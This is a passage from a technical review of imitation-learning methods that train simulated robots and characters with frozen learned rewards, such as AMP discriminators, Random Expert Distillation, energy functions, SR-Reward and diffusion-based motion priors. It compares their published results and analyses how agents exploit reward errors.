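| Crawl | 0.011 | 0.285 |
| **Average** | 0.046 | 0.246 |

Mu and colleagues report these errors in metres, but the formula in their appendix averages squared distances. If they used that formula as printed, 0.246 corresponds to a typical distance of about half a metre, and 0.046 to about 21 centimetres. The ranking is the same either way.

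The frozen discriminator was still useful for walking, where the error rose by only 1.6 centimetres on the published scale. The error rose much more on the acrobatic clips, but the difficulty of the motion cannot fully explain the poor results. Ordinary AMP imitated crawling more accurately than any other clip, yet the new policies trained on its frozen discriminator failed to crawl properly.

### Falling accuracy as a sign of exploitation

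Mu and colleagues observed that the frozen discriminator's accuracy fell while the new policy trained. They conclude that the policy was exploiting the discriminator's errors, often through unnatural behaviour that received a high score. They give no curve or figures for the fall.

A frozen discriminator's decisions about the recordings cannot change, so its accuracy can fall only if it mistakes more of the agent's motion for recorded motion. Successful imitation also lowers accuracy in this way. Suppose the discriminator correctly accepts 90% of the recorded motion. If the agent matched the recordings perfectly, the discriminator would also accept 90% of the agent's motion, and would be right about only 10% of it. With equal amounts of recorded and agent motion, its overall accuracy would be 50%.

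A fall in accuracy towards 50% is therefore consistent with both exploitation and successful imitation. An accuracy clearly below 50% would be stronger evidence of exploitation, because the discriminator would then classify the agent's motion as real more often than the recordings, which perfect imitation cannot cause. Mu and colleagues do not report what level the accuracy fell to.

Exploitation is still the best explanation, because the independent measurements got worse as the agent's discriminator score rose. Better imitation should have raised style accuracy and brought the motion closer to the recorded clips, but the finished agents had an average style accuracy of 0.205 and more than five times ordinary AMP's tracking error. Freezing the discriminator also rules out instability from alternating updates.

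### Why the discriminator fails with a new policy

A discriminator at the end of a run has recently trained mostly against a single, nearly finished policy. In Peng and colleagues' settings for AMP, the replay buffer holds 100,000 transitions and the agent collects 4,096 per round, so the buffer covers about 24 rounds. A complete run lasts at least 100 million transitions, or about 24,000 rounds. If new transitions replace the oldest ones, the final discriminator stopped training on the agent's early mistakes long before the run ended. Mu and colleagues may have used a different buffer, but any buffer that covers only the recent past has this effect.

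Suppose the old policy's last fault in the HighKnees style was to lift each knee slightly too late. The discriminator's latest updates would then mostly train it to detect the delay. A new policy might instead lean backwards and drag its feet. Recent updates did not train the discriminator to reject this movement, so the score it gives depends largely on extrapolation. If the score is high, the new policy learns to repeat the movement, and no later update corrects the score.

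Mu and colleagues similarly argue that the new policy produces severely out-of-distribution inputs, and that the resulting reward errors lead it to behaviour that does not suit the task. AMP's usual safeguards do little to prevent this. The gradient penalty applies only to recorded motion, so it does not constrain the discriminator's output elsewhere. The style reward cannot exceed 1, but the policy can still exploit it if some unnatural movement scores near that limit.

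A second weakness appears if the first run goes well. As in the two-action example, the best discriminator no longer separates behaviours that the expert and the old policy show equally often. It gives them all a style reward close to 0.75, so a new policy learns little from that reward.

A flat reward could explain why some characters walked to the target and ignored the style, but it does not explain the steering result. Apart from further rewarding the agent for staying upright, a constant added to the reward would not stop it from learning to steer from the task reward, so its score should have been near 0.901. With equal weights, giving up 0.66 of the task reward per step is worthwhile only if the style reward rises by at least as much, and from 0.75 it can rise by only 0.25. The frozen discriminator must therefore have scored competent steering far below some less useful movement, or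 misled the policy before it had learned to steer.

The fall in accuracy is also evidence that the discriminators in these runs were not already flat, since a flat discriminator would have had an accuracy near 50% from the start. They evidently rejected much of the new policies' early motion, then accepted more of it as training continued.

### Reusing the discriminator with its original policy

*ASE* (2022), an earlier method, had more success with a frozen discriminator. It trains a low-level policy adversarially on 187 motion clips, about half an hour in total, which include walking, running and fighting with a sword and shield. The low-level policy receives a code that selects a skill. For a new task, a high-level policy chooses codes six times a second, and the low-level policy, now fixed, turns them into joint movements.

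The discriminator from the first stage is frozen too, and supplies part of the high-level policy's reward:

r = 0.9 · r_task − 0.1 · log(1 − D)

Without the second term, the character tended to jitter, partly because the high-level policy could switch skills abruptly. Adding the term made its movement smoother and its transitions between skills more natural. According to *ASE*, training against a fixed discriminator often leads to exploitation, but the low-level policy restricted the character's behaviour enough to largely eliminate it. The evidence is a comparison of videos, and exploitation was not measured. The paper attributes the earlier observation of exploitation to Peng and colleagues, but their discussion presents reuse as an idea for future work.

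The restriction matters because the policy that trained with the discriminator still produces every movement. The high-level policy can combine skills in unfamiliar sequences, but it cannot control the joints directly. It also cannot output an extreme code, because all codes have the same length in both the first stage and later tasks. AMP-Frozen does not limit its new policy in these ways.

The discriminator in *ASE* had probably also seen more varied behaviour. During the first stage, the low-level policy received random codes, switched between them within an episode, and earned an extra reward for making the skills distinguishable. One episode in ten started with the character in a random fallen position. The style reward had a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in AMP, so the policy had less to gain from exploiting it. No experiment tested these differences separately, so the success may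 not be due to the low-level policy alone.

The restriction lowered the return on a location task, where agents trained from scratch on the task reward reached 0.67, compared with 0.45 for *ASE*. The agents trained from scratch often achieved this with erratic, high-energy movements that the low-level policy would have made difficult.

### How far the result applies

Mu and colleagues conclude that adversarial motion priors cannot be reused effectively, even for identical tasks. Their results support this for a discriminator taken from the end of an ordinary AMP run and used to train an unrestricted new policy. The evidence for the broader conclusion is limited because the comparison does not cover discriminators saved earlier in a run, smaller style weights, or new policies that start from the old one. The evidence also comes from one group, which included AMP-Frozen as a baseline for its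 own frozen diffusion reward and so had little reason to look for the best way to freeze a discriminator.

The benchmark also tests only one kind of adversarially trained network, AMP's discriminator. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) describes adversarial inverse reinforcement learning as recovering a reward function that can train policies afterwards. A network designed for that purpose might work better when frozen than AMP's discriminator does.

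More varied negative examples would address the suspected cause directly. Peng and colleagues suggested training motion priors on data from a larger and more diverse set of tasks. A discriminator could also learn from many past policies, including their clumsy early versions, so that it recognised more of a new policy's mistakes. But the new policy would still be optimising against the discriminator's remaining errors, and AMP-Frozen used only one finished run for each discriminator, so it does not show how many past policies would be enough.

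One could also combine several frozen discriminators and use the lowest score. A similar ensemble of fixed reward networks helped Xu and Denil's walking agent only at first. Discriminators from separate AMP runs might have more varied weaknesses, since each would have trained against a different policy. *SkillX* (2026), which applies AMP to humanoid football, also uses several discriminators, but each scores a single skill. Only the discriminator for the current skill supplies the reward, so the others cannot lower the score of a movement that exploits it.

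## Rewards fitted to expert data alone

An expert-only reward does not depend on the mistakes of any earlier policy, unlike the discriminator in AMP-Frozen. It is weak on unfamiliar behaviour because it has no negative examples of such behaviour.

### Predicting the output of a random network

*Random Expert Distillation* (RED), the fixed reward that did badly on Lunar Lander, adapts a technique for detecting novelty in reinforcement learning. RED has four steps.

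1. Create a neural network with random weights and never train it. For each state-action pair it outputs a list of numbers, which are arbitrary but always the same for the same pair.
2. Train another network, the predictor, to output the same numbers on the expert's pairs.
3. For any new pair, let e(s, a) be the squared difference between the two outputs, and set the reward to r(s, a) = exp(−σ · e(s, a)).
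4. Train the agent on this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The predictor matches the random network best on inputs like those it trained on, so a small error suggests that a pair resembles the expert's data. σ is chosen so that most expert pairs receive a reward close to 1. If expert pairs have an error of about 0.01 and σ is 10, they receive a reward of 0.90, while a pair with an error of 0.5 receives less than 0.01.

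The reward approximates the support of the expert's behaviour, which is the set of state-action pairs the expert ever produces. Ideally, it would be 1 on the support and 0 elsewhere. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, only that action is rewarded, and an agent that receives the reward at every step copies the expert exactly. But if the expert sometimes takes each possible action in every state, the ideal reward is 1 everywhere and the agent can learn nothing from it.

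The two networks' outputs can also match by chance on a pair unlike any in the expert's data, so a small error does not prove that a pair is familiar. *Random Expert Distillation* reduces this risk by comparing many outputs at once, but for neural networks this does not rule it out. In the example above, an unfamiliar pair with an accidental error of 0.02 would receive a reward of 0.82. An agent that found such a pair could exploit it for the rest of training. A predictor that reproduced the random network perfectly would give every pair a reward of 1, though this did not happen in the experiments.

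For a driving task, RED adds a penalty for episodes that end in unfamiliar situations such as crashes. If r̄ is the average reward on the expert's data, the terminal reward is

r_term = −σ₂ · r̄ if r(s_T, a_T) < σ₃ · r̄, and 0 otherwise

where s_T and a_T are the last state and action, and σ₂ and σ₃ are constants. (The published definition of r̄ contains a minus sign, under which the penalty would never apply, so this is presumably the intended formula.) With r̄ = 0.9, σ₂ = 10 and σ₃ = 0.5, an episode that ends on a reward below 0.45 costs the agent 9 points.

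### Results with complete demonstrations

*Random Expert Distillation* compares RED with GAIL on five simulated robots, using four complete demonstrations per robot from a trained agent. The table gives average true returns and standard deviations over 50 evaluation runs.

| Task | GAIL | RED |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3614 ± 7 | 3626 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4516 ± 550 | 3072 ± 85 |
| Reacher | −32 ± 40 | −10 ± 5 |
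| Walker2d | 4878 ± 2848 | 4481 ± 21 |
| Ant | 3187 ± 904 | 3553 ± 349 |

RED's average was clearly lower than GAIL's only on HalfCheetah, and its policies were more consistent on all five tasks. On Walker2d, GAIL had the higher average but varied so much that some of its runs must have been poor. However, RED needed a cloned starting policy on HalfCheetah and Ant, and GAIL did not. The paper suggests that GAIL's changing reward encourages the agent to explore and that a fixed reward does not.

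In the driving task, a person drove once along a straight track with obstacles in its three lanes. All the agents started from a policy cloned from this single demonstration, and their score was the distance they drove without a collision. Over five runs, the cloned policy averaged 1033. GAIL again ended below it, at 795, while RED averaged 4825 and completed the track in its best run, with the maximum score of 7485. During training, GAIL's agent often lost the ability to avoid an obstacle after the discriminator changed.

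Only the fixed-reward methods in this comparison received the terminal penalty, which favours RED, so part of its advantage may come from the penalty rather than from fixing the reward. The random network is not essential, since a variant that instead measures how well a network reproduces its input averaged 4378.

### What happens when the data are sparse

In a 2020 paper, Wang and the same three colleagues tested RED with less data, and it did much worse. They kept only every 20th step of each demonstration, as in the original GAIL experiments, so four demonstrations contain about 200 state-action pairs. The table gives the returns of the best of five training runs. The GAIL column uses the bounded reward, and the "Product" column multiplies this reward by RED's.

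| Task | Cloning | RED | GAIL, bounded | Product | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 312 | 1056 | 3811 | 3812 | 3778 |
| Reacher | −8.8 | −9.1 | −8.3 | −7.4 | −3.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 1892 | −0.2 | 4510 | 4632 | 4160 |
| Walker2d | 248 | 2373 | 5388 | 5439 | 5506 |
| Ant | 1752 | 1006 | 3413 | 4176 | 4821 |
| Humanoid | 539 | 6012 | 10133 | 10590 | 10413 |

RED beat behavioral cloning on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, but lost to it on HalfCheetah and Ant. Sparse data may not be the only cause of those losses, because HalfCheetah and Ant were also the two robots on which RED had needed to start from a cloned policy when it was given complete demonstrations.

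Some of RED's scores suggest that the robots hardly moved. On HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends mainly on speed, RED scored −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The standard versions of Hopper and Ant give one point for each step the robot stays upright, for up to 1000 steps. RED scored 1056 on Hopper and 1006 on Ant, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 8.6. Kostrikov and colleagues' agents also reached about 1000 on Hopper when trained with a constant reward.

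An agent could exploit RED simply by standing still near the starting position, because every demonstration begins there and nearby states resemble the expert data. But Wang and colleagues do not report the learned rewards, so the agents may instead have failed to find a better behaviour. GAIL with its usual formula did about as badly on Ant, so this outcome is not limited to fixed rewards.

On Humanoid, with 80 demonstrations, RED learned a worse gait but never crashed in 50 evaluation runs. GAIL with the bounded reward had a much higher average but occasionally crashed, with a standard deviation of 1859. Multiplying the two rewards reduced the standard deviation to 52. The product also gave the best average on Ant, although RED alone did worse than behavioral cloning there.

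Wang and colleagues attribute the product's advantage to its behavior outside the expert's support, where a low value from one reward can offset a mistakenly high value from the other. Adding the two rewards worked noticeably worse in preliminary tests, because a high value from either is enough to attract the agent. Their theoretical argument assumes that both rewards approach zero outside the support as the expert data grow, and it does not cover the instability of alternating training.

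The Lunar Lander experiments show that small errors in a fixed reward can matter. After touching the ground, the agent should do nothing. RED rewarded this action only slightly more than the alternatives, while the product rewarded it much more. A reward can therefore rank the expert's action correctly and still give the agent little incentive to choose it.

Later methods also use prediction error. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) computes it from the internal states of a learned model of the environment, and *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) uses it to label existing recordings with rewards. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) also builds on a random network, but returns to training the reward and the agent together with an adversarial objective.

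### Energy as a reward

An expert-only reward can also measure how common a pair is in the expert's behaviour, instead of only whether it occurs. Liu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, do this with an energy function E, which is low for common pairs and high for rare ones:

p_E(s, a) = exp(−E(s, a)) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is hard to compute, but the reward does not require it. Taking logarithms gives log p_E = −E − log Z, so leaving out Z only shifts every reward by the same amount. This shift does not affect which policy is best when all episodes have the same length, but it can cause termination bias when episode lengths vary.

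Liu and colleagues train the energy network by denoising. They take an expert pair x, add random noise with standard deviation ν to obtain y, and train the network to minimise

‖x − (y − ν² · ∇E(y))‖²

The gradient ∇E(y) points in the direction where energy rises fastest. The expression in brackets therefore moves the noisy pair toward lower energy, and the loss is small if this brings the pair back to the original. This training makes the energy low around the expert's data without using any examples from an agent. The network is then fixed, and the agent's reward is −E, possibly rescaled and shifted.

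*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) describes the same two-stage design in NEAR, a more recent method that also uses a denoising model as a reward.

The loss covers only points that the added noise can reach from the expert's data. Further away, the energy may happen to be low, so the energy-based reward, like RED's, can be wrongly high at points unlike the expert's data.

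### Why the expert's density is not enough

Even a perfect density can lead to the wrong behaviour. One measure of the difference between the agent's occupancy measure and the expert's is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p_agent ‖ p_E) = E_agent[log p_agent(s, a) − log p_E(s, a)]

which is zero if the two occupancy measures are equal and positive otherwise. Reversing the sign and separating the terms gives

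−KL(p_agent ‖ p_E) = E_agent[log p_E(s, a)] + H(p_agent)

where H(p_agent) = −E_agent[log p_agent(s, a)] is the entropy of the agent's occupancy measure. It is high when the agent spreads its time over many states and actions. An agent that maximises both terms matches the expert. If it maximises only the first, it does best by staying wherever the expert's density is highest, as far as the environment allows.

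Suppose a robot arm at rest can either wait or reach for a button. After reaching, it presses the button and returns to rest. The expert spends 60% of its steps waiting, 20% reaching and 20% pressing. The log-density rewards are −0.51 for waiting and −1.61 for each of the other two actions.

The expert's average reward is −0.95, while an agent that always waits and never presses the button receives −0.51. The fixed reward alone therefore ranks the waiting agent above the expert. Adding the entropy term reverses this order. The expert's occupancy measure has an entropy of 0.95, which brings its total to exactly zero. The waiting agent has an entropy of zero, so its total remains −0.51.

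Many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, but usually for the policy's choice of action in each state. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, distinguish this from the occupancy entropy in the formula. The two are related by

H(p_agent) = H(π) + H(states)

where H(π) is the average randomness of the agent's actions and H(states) measures how widely it spreads its time over states. In the earlier two-action example there was only one state, so H(states) was zero and the policy's entropy was enough. Liu and colleagues use only H(π) in their general derivation too, although H(states) changes with the policy. The table shows how this affects the robot arm over long episodes.

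| What the agent maximises | Share of steps spent waiting |
|---|---|
| Log-density reward only | 100% |
| Log-density reward plus policy entropy | 83% |
| Log-density reward plus occupancy entropy | 60%, like the expert |

With only a policy-entropy bonus, the agent still waits too often because the reward depends on both how typical an action is in its state and how typical the state is. The expert's log-probability of the action, log π_E(a | s), depends only on how typical the action is in its state. Using this log-probability as the reward, with a policy-entropy bonus, the agent would wait 60% of the time. CoPT-AIL starts from an estimate of this log-probability.

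An agent can also exploit RED by repeating one step of a task. RED's ideal reward would give 1 for waiting, reaching and pressing alike, so an agent that waited forever would get as much reward as one that did the whole task. Kim and colleagues point out that fixed rewards of this kind are not guaranteed to recover the expert's policy.

Their own method, Neural Density Imitation, estimates the expert's density and then adds rewards that increase a lower bound on the occupancy entropy. These rewards encourage random actions and favour states from which the next state is predictable. They are computed from samples of the agent's recent behaviour, so the total reward changes during training even though the density estimate stays fixed. Kim and colleagues report that the method needs few demonstrations on standard control tasks, but it relies on an accurate density estimate, which is difficult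 to obtain from a small dataset with many dimensions.

### Results of energy-based imitation

Liu and colleagues saw an agent repeat its movements in a task where a point moves around a plane. They drew 4,000 samples along a desired path, fitted an energy function to the positions, and rewarded the agent for staying where the energy was low. The agent tended to move back and forth near the starting point, and completed the path only after they added a reward for moving along one axis. The energy function had captured the path correctly, so the failure came from how the agent used the reward.

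In a simpler one-dimensional task, the energy-based agent quickly approached the expert's average action but varied less than the expert, as would be expected of a policy that favours the most common actions. GAIL reached a similar result, but its training was slower and less stable. RED did not imitate the expert accurately.

They also tested five simulated robots with four demonstrations from imperfect experts. The table gives the true returns at the end of training.

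| Task | Cloning | GAIL | RED | Energy-based | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 179 | 300 | 140 | 472 | 1515 |
| Hopper | 28 | 1673 | 641 | 1041 | 1407 |
| Walker2d | 312 | 329 | 641 | 2335 | 2637 |
| Swimmer | 6 | 24 | −4 | 58 | 122 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 139 | 327 | 6400 | 8988 | 6129 |

The energy-based reward did better than cloning on every task and better than GAIL on four of them. It exceeded the expert on the pendulum task, where the agent has to keep two connected poles upright. Repeating the expert's most common state may help there, because the goal is to stay balanced. On Hopper, however, its score of 1041, with a standard deviation of only 0.5, again suggests that the robot stayed upright but hardly moved.

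GAIL was at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues reported its final policy. It had done well earlier on the pendulum, then deteriorated. With better demonstrations, they selected the best policy from each run instead, and the results were mixed:

| Task | GAIL | Energy-based | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | −86 | 238 | 255 |
| Hopper | 3118 | 2402 | 3286 |
| Walker2d | 4093 | 3027 | 4807 |

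Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores on Hopper and Walker2d to an inaccurate energy model, since they used a simple network without regularisation. The Lunar Lander result looks much better than RED's, but GAIL scored 258 in Wang and colleagues' default version of the game and −86 in Liu and colleagues' study. Because the same baseline differs so much, the two fixed rewards cannot safely be compared across studies.

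On Hopper and Walker2d with imperfect demonstrations, a half-trained energy network gave better results than a fully trained one. Liu and colleagues think the half-trained network's smoother reward gave the agent more guidance, whereas the fully trained network gave almost no useful reward away from the expert's data. An accurate density can therefore be hard to learn from even when the agent is not exploiting it.

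### SR-Reward and generated negative examples

Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, try to reduce false familiarity by generating negative examples from the demonstrations. Their reward uses the successor representation, which predicts what the expert will encounter after a given state and action:

M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ · M(s′, a′)

Here φ(s, a) is a vector of features describing the current state and action, and s′ and a′ are the next recorded state and action. M is therefore the discounted sum of the features along the rest of the expert's trajectory. The reward is the length of this vector, ‖M(s, a)‖.

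Azad and colleagues interpret this length as an estimate of how often the expert visits the pair, based on an earlier result about successor representations. This is only approximate, since M describes what follows a pair, not how often the expert reaches it. The state features in their method are never negative and sum to 1, so the length also depends on how repetitive the future is. If a future's features sum to 10, the length is 10 when the whole total is in one feature and 7.1 when it is split equally between two. The reward may thus favour states after which the expert keeps doing much the same thing, which would again encourage repetition. Azad and colleagues leave a theoretical justification for using the length to future work.

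To create negative examples, they add random noise to recorded states and actions. They then train the reward of each altered pair towards the original reward multiplied by

exp(−d / w²)

where d is the distance between the original and altered features and w controls how fast the reward falls. On the robot manipulation tasks, w is 0.3. An altered pair at a distance of 0.05 should then keep 57% of the original reward, and one at a distance of 0.2 only 11%.

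A test on recordings of a simulated hand moving an object shows that negative examples help the learned reward distinguish expert data from similar inputs. Azad and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to expert recordings and calculated the reward. Even substantial noise reduced the reward only modestly without negative examples, but the reward fell sharply with them. This test directly measures false familiarity, though it does not involve an agent searching for errors in the reward.

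The main experiments use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from existing recordings without acting in the environment. The table compares cloning with SparseQL, an offline algorithm trained on either SR-Reward or the true reward. Scores are averages and standard deviations over five training runs, and a score of 100 is roughly the expert's level. The last three datasets have no true reward.

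| Task | Cloning | SR-Reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86 ± 4 | 82 ± 7 | 87 ± 5 |
| Hopper | 109 ± 4 | 110 ± 1 | 110 ± 3 |
| HalfCheetah | 105 ± 2 | 106 ± 1 | 106 ± 1 |
| Walker2d | 71 ± 15 | 74 ± 8 | 84 ± 14 |
| Opening a door | 77 ± 22 | 104 ± 2 | 78 ± 24 |
| Hammering | 114 ± 5 | 117 ± 4 | 71 ± 19 |
| Rotating a pen | 105 ± 6 | 105 ± 4 | 109 ± 4 |
| Moving an object | 93 ± 4 | 91 ± 7 | 81 ± 8 |
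| Picking up a cube | 92 ± 4 | 97 ± 2 | – |
| Stacking cubes | 51 ± 4 | 71 ± 18 | – |
| Turning a tap | 20 ± 1 | 52 ± 9 | – |

SR-Reward did about as well as cloning on most tasks and clearly better on opening a door, stacking cubes and turning a tap. A different offline algorithm also beat cloning on stacking cubes and turning a tap, with scores of 71 and 35. Negative examples gave similar or better results on the three tasks without a true reward. Azad and colleagues did not include GAIL or RED in this comparison, so it does not show whether SR-Reward is better than adversarial training or other expert-only rewards.

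It is also a weak test of exploitation. SparseQL is designed to avoid actions outside its dataset, so the agent has little chance to search for unfamiliar behaviour with a high reward. The generated negatives are made by adding small amounts of noise, so they all lie near the demonstrations. They cannot correct the reward for a robot that has fallen over if no demonstration comes close to that state.

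Azad and colleagues tested this limit by training the reward offline, freezing it, and letting a new HalfCheetah agent act freely for a million training steps. The agent performed notably worse than one trained on the true reward, although negative examples helped somewhat. They attribute the drop to incorrect rewards in unfamiliar states. This is plausible, but they report only the agent's task performance, so it is unclear whether the agent exploited high rewards or simply received poor guidance.

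## Frozen denoising models as rewards for simulated characters

SR-Reward and Liu and colleagues' energy function both used noise in training, but only enough to cover behaviour close to the demonstrations. Two newer methods for simulated human characters use many levels of noise, some strong enough to hide the original movement almost completely. Both train a denoising model on recorded motion, freeze it, and derive the agent's reward from its output. One is Score-Matching Motion Priors (SMP), which Mu and colleagues compared with AMP-Frozen.

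### Why noise extends a reward beyond the expert's data

Suppose an expert walks past an obstacle at position 0. Half of the time the expert passes one metre to its left, at −1, and half of the time one metre to its right, at 1. An untrained agent might wander to position 5.

If researchers add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the expert's positions, practically none of the noisy examples fall near 5, so a model trained on them can only extrapolate there. With a standard deviation of 4, position 5 is one standard deviation from the expert's nearest position, so noisy examples are common around it. A model that learns to remove this noise also learns that the expert's data lie to the left. The model estimates the score, which is the gradient of the noisy data's log density and points towards more probable behaviour.

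Heavy noise also hides detail. At a standard deviation of 4, the expert's two positions blur into a single peak at 0, so an agent that moved toward that peak would walk into the obstacle. Light noise keeps the two positions apart but doesn't reliably guide an agent at 5, so a useful reward needs both heavy and light noise.

### NEAR and its fifty noise levels

In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoids to walk, run, punch and kick from motion-capture recordings. NEAR's energy function is high near the expert's data and low elsewhere, so it can serve directly as a reward. Liu and colleagues use the opposite convention. Like AMP's discriminator, NEAR's energy function takes two consecutive states as input.

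For training, they take a recorded pair of states x, add noise with standard deviation σ to obtain x′, and adjust the network so that the gradient of its energy at x′ matches

(x − x′) / σ²

This vector points from the noisy pair back to the recording. σ takes 50 values between 20 and 0.01.

The agent first trains on the energy for the heaviest noise level. When the agent's average energy has risen by a set percentage, the algorithm switches to the next lighter noise level, and if the energy falls by that percentage, it switches back. This procedure, called annealing, is meant to guide the agent broadly while it performs poorly and more exactly as it improves.

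The formula for the energy limits what annealing can do. All 50 levels share one network:

e(x, σ) = e(x) / σ

The energies at different levels are therefore the same function multiplied by different constants, so they rank individual movements in the same order. Each switch to a lighter level multiplies differences in energy by about 1.17, the ratio between neighbouring values of σ. This can strengthen a weak reward, but it cannot turn the single hump in the obstacle example into two.

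A further formula compares the energy with the agent's recent results before the agent receives it:

tanh((r − r′) / 10)

Here r is the energy plus any task reward, and r′ is the highest average reward from the last three policy updates. Although the network is frozen, the reward is not strictly fixed, because the same movement can earn a high reward early in training and a low one later.

Diwan and colleagues trained NEAR and AMP five times on each of six motions, without any task reward. The table gives the average distance between the agent's body parts and the expert's, measured relative to the pelvis after aligning the two motions in time. Lower values are better.

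| Motion | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

NEAR matched AMP on walking and roughly matched it on running. It did worse on the other four motions, most clearly on the two with only one clip each. These results come from the 20 trajectories with the highest reward in each run, so they describe the agent's highest-reward behaviour rather than its typical behaviour.

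NEAR did better than AMP on some other measurements. Its walking characters moved at 1.25 metres per second, close to the expert's 1.31, while AMP's moved at 1.87. When the character also had to run to a target, NEAR's task return was 1.74 and AMP's was −0.15.

On the mummy walk, however, NEAR's characters averaged 0.33 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.40, compared with 0.73 for the expert. Some runs must have produced characters that moved very slowly or not at all. A character can satisfy a reward based on the expert's density by standing in a familiar pose, as the robot arm did earlier by waiting. Diwan and colleagues instead attribute the poor single-clip results to how hard it is to capture the expert's distribution from so little data. They argue that AMP suffers less because its discriminator only has to classify.

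The agent's return also often dropped when the noise level changed, especially at the lighter levels. They attribute this to the new energy function being poorly defined for some of the agent's current behaviour. The scaling formula may provide a simpler explanation. If the energy of the agent's motion is negative, dividing it by a smaller σ makes it more negative even when the agent behaves exactly as before. A drop when the noise level changes therefore does not prove that the agent got worse.

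The evidence that annealing helps is weak. With a single noise level of about 9.2, the error was 0.49 on walking and 0.62 on running, much the same as with annealing. On the crane pose, the error rose from 0.94 with annealing to 1.38 without it, but with a standard deviation of 0.80. When the agent also received a task reward, the crane pose was slightly better without annealing.

Diwan and colleagues also examined AMP's discriminator, which NEAR is meant to replace. They paused AMP runs on the walking task and retrained the discriminator against the fixed policy. Within 75 updates it perfectly separated the recordings from the agent's motion, which would leave the agent with a flat reward. They call it an open question why adversarial training still works about as well as score-based methods. They suggest that the agent's changing behaviour may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect.

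### How SMP scores a movement

NEAR applies its energy function directly to the agent's motion. SMP adds noise to the agent's motion first, then measures how well a frozen diffusion model can identify that noise.

1. Before any policy training, a diffusion model learns from recorded clips of ten frames. It receives a noisy clip and one of 50 noise levels, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The model then stays frozen.
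2. While a policy trains, the algorithm takes the agent's last ten frames, x, and mixes them with random noise ε: x_i = √ᾱ_i · x + √(1 − ᾱ_i) · ε. The constant ᾱ_i falls from near 1 towards 0 as the noise level i rises.
3. The frozen model estimates the noise as ε̂_i, and the squared error is e_i = ‖ε̂_i − ε‖².
4. The algorithm does this at levels 22, 15 and 8, with new noise each time, and divides each error by its running average μ_i.
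5. The reward is r = exp(−(w/3) · Σ e_i/μ_i), where w sets how quickly it falls as the errors grow.

A little algebra shows why an error in guessing noise measures resemblance to the recordings. Subtracting the estimated noise from x_i and rescaling gives x̂, the model's reconstruction of the original movement. Substituting x̂ into the mixing formula yields

e_i = ᾱ_i / (1 − ᾱ_i) · ‖x − x̂‖²

The error is therefore the squared distance between the agent's movement and the model's reconstruction of it, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the noise grows. Since the model has learned to reconstruct only recorded movements, it tends to reconstruct an unusual movement as something closer to a recorded one, which makes the distance large.

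The obstacle example shows what different noise levels contribute. The table gives an ideal denoising model's average error for an agent at each of three positions.

| Agent's position | Light noise (ᾱ = 0.9) | Heavy noise (ᾱ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, like the expert | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0, into the obstacle | 6.7 | 0.01 |
| 5, far away | 144 | 2.3 |

With light noise, the reward clearly separates the expert's position from the obstacle. With heavy noise, the obstacle scores higher, because the model's best guess is then close to the average of left and right. Mu and colleagues warn of the same effect, that too much noise may lead the policy to generic or averaged movements.

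The value of 144 assumes an ideal model. A real network might output something quite different, because after light noise the agent's position is still 12 standard deviations of noise away from the nearest comparable training example. After heavy noise, the distance is only 1.3 standard deviations, so the value of 2.3 is much more reliable.

The remaining steps address problems with the reward's scale. Earlier methods usually drew one noise level at random for each evaluation, and because the error depends strongly on the level, the same movement could receive very different rewards. Mu and colleagues scored one clip 1,024 times and found that averaging over three fixed levels reduced the variance of the error from 1.14 to about 0.00001. Dividing by the running average stops the lightest noise from dominating the sum, as it otherwise would in the example. The exponential keeps the reward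 between 0 and 1. If the running average follows the agent's own errors, the scale of the reward still shifts as the agent improves, even though the model does not change.

SMP also uses the frozen diffusion model to generate starting poses for training episodes. Imitation methods commonly start episodes from recorded poses, because an agent that always begins standing may train for a long time before it reaches the middle of a cartwheel. On two tasks, agents learned about as quickly from generated poses as from recorded ones, so Mu and colleagues could discard the recordings once the diffusion model was trained.

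### SMP's results and ablations

In the walking-style tests, a single diffusion model trained on all 20 hours of 100STYLE supplied the reward for all 12 styles, with a label to select the style. AMP needed a separate discriminator for each style. SMP and co-trained AMP both had an average style accuracy of 0.962, and the average task return was 0.879 for SMP and 0.874 for AMP.

The averages are equal, but the two methods were weak on different styles. SMP's accuracy on Skip was 0.646, with a standard deviation of 0.350, while AMP scored 0.985. AMP was weak on HandsBetweenLegs, where it scored 0.690 and SMP scored 0.978. SMP's characters still had a task return of 0.891 on Skip, so they reached the target without reliably skipping. It is unclear whether they had found some other movement that the frozen model scored highly or had not learned the style.

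SMP also did well on the tasks without a style label, scoring 0.914 on steering, 0.793 on target location and 0.918 on target speed, ahead of both AMP and agents without any motion reward. The lead was largest on dodgeball, where SMP scored 0.733 and AMP 0.233. SMP's characters learned to jump and dodge, although the recordings contained only running. Mu and colleagues suggest that AMP's changing reward becomes unstable when a task requires movements very unlike the recordings.

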